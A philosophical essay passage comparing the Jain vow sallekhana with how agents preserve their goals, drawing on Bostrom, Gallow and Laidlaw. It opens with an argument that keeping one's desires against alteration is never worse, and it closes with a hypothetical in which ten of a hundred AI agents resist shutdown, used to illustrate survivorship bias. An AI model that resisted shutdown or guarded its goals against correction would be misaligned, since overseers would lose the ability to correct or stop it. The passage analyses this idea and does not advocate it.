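Suppose Sia will soon choose between a piano and a boat. If she lets someone alter her desires now, she will certainly choose the piano. Otherwise, she will choose whichever she prefers today. The alteration makes no difference if she prefers the piano, but if she prefers the boat, she ends up without it. So if she cares only about which one she gets, keeping her desires is never worse and sometimes better.

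A person who takes the vow of sallekhana faces a similar threat, because hunger, pain and fear may later make them want something else. Much of the ceremony protects the goal from this change without keeping the body alive. The promise is public and lifelong, the teacher gives reminders, and grieving relatives are absent.

Gallow says that an agent that binds its future self is like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without following them. Decision theorists distinguish between "resolute" agents, which stick to a plan even when something else later looks better, and "sophisticated" agents, which predict what they will want later and plan around it. Gallow points out that a sophisticated agent that can bind itself will behave exactly like a resolute one. Jain writers seem to have doubted that many people are resolute on their own, which would explain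 why the *Candavejjhaya* recommends having a teacher at the deathbed.

Unlike someone who keeps the lifelong vow, Ulysses could expect his crew to untie him after the ship passed the Sirens, and he could then say whether he was glad to have been tied up. The features of the vow that protect a goal also make it dangerous for someone who has really changed their mind.

The vow also may not preserve a desire at all. If Laidlaw is right, the person doesn't have to keep wanting what they vowed to do, much as someone who has posted a letter doesn't have to keep wanting it to arrive. Bostrom and Gallow have in mind an agent whose goal guides each new choice. In sallekhana, an earlier decision guides much of what the person does, with help from other people.

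### How a goal outlasts the people who die for it

Sallekhana shows that a mind can hold a goal that eventually favours death, but not how common such goals are among possible minds. People are a poor sample of those minds because they all descend from ancestors who lived long enough to have children, so evolution has probably made goals that favour an early death rarer among people than among minds in general. An engineer can deliberately give a machine such a goal, as with a space probe built to crash into an asteroid. The rarity of the fast among people is therefore weak evidence of how often an artificial agent would have a reason to end itself.

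Sallekhana has lasted because other people pass it on. Without them, a goal that favours death might disappear, since a person who dies for it can no longer pursue or teach it. Amarchand-ji Nahar took Srimad Rajcandra as his model, and after Amarchand-ji's death his neighbours in Jaipur told Laidlaw about him. People have remembered other such deaths for much longer through the legend of the monk Khandaga and the epitaphs at Sravana Belgola.

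The timing of the fast makes the practice easier to pass on. Someone who takes the vow at eighty has had time to raise children or, as a monk, to train disciples. A sect that urged its members to fast to death at twenty would keep losing future parents and teachers, and could last only by finding new converts. Jains need not have made their rules for this reason, but such rules make a tradition much more likely to survive.

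The same kind of selection could mislead people about artificial agents. Suppose a company tries to switch off a hundred agents, and ninety accept shutdown while ten manage to resist it. Someone who studied only the ten still running would conclude that agents preserve themselves. But the company also decides which agents to build next, and it has good reason to copy the ninety that accepted shutdown.
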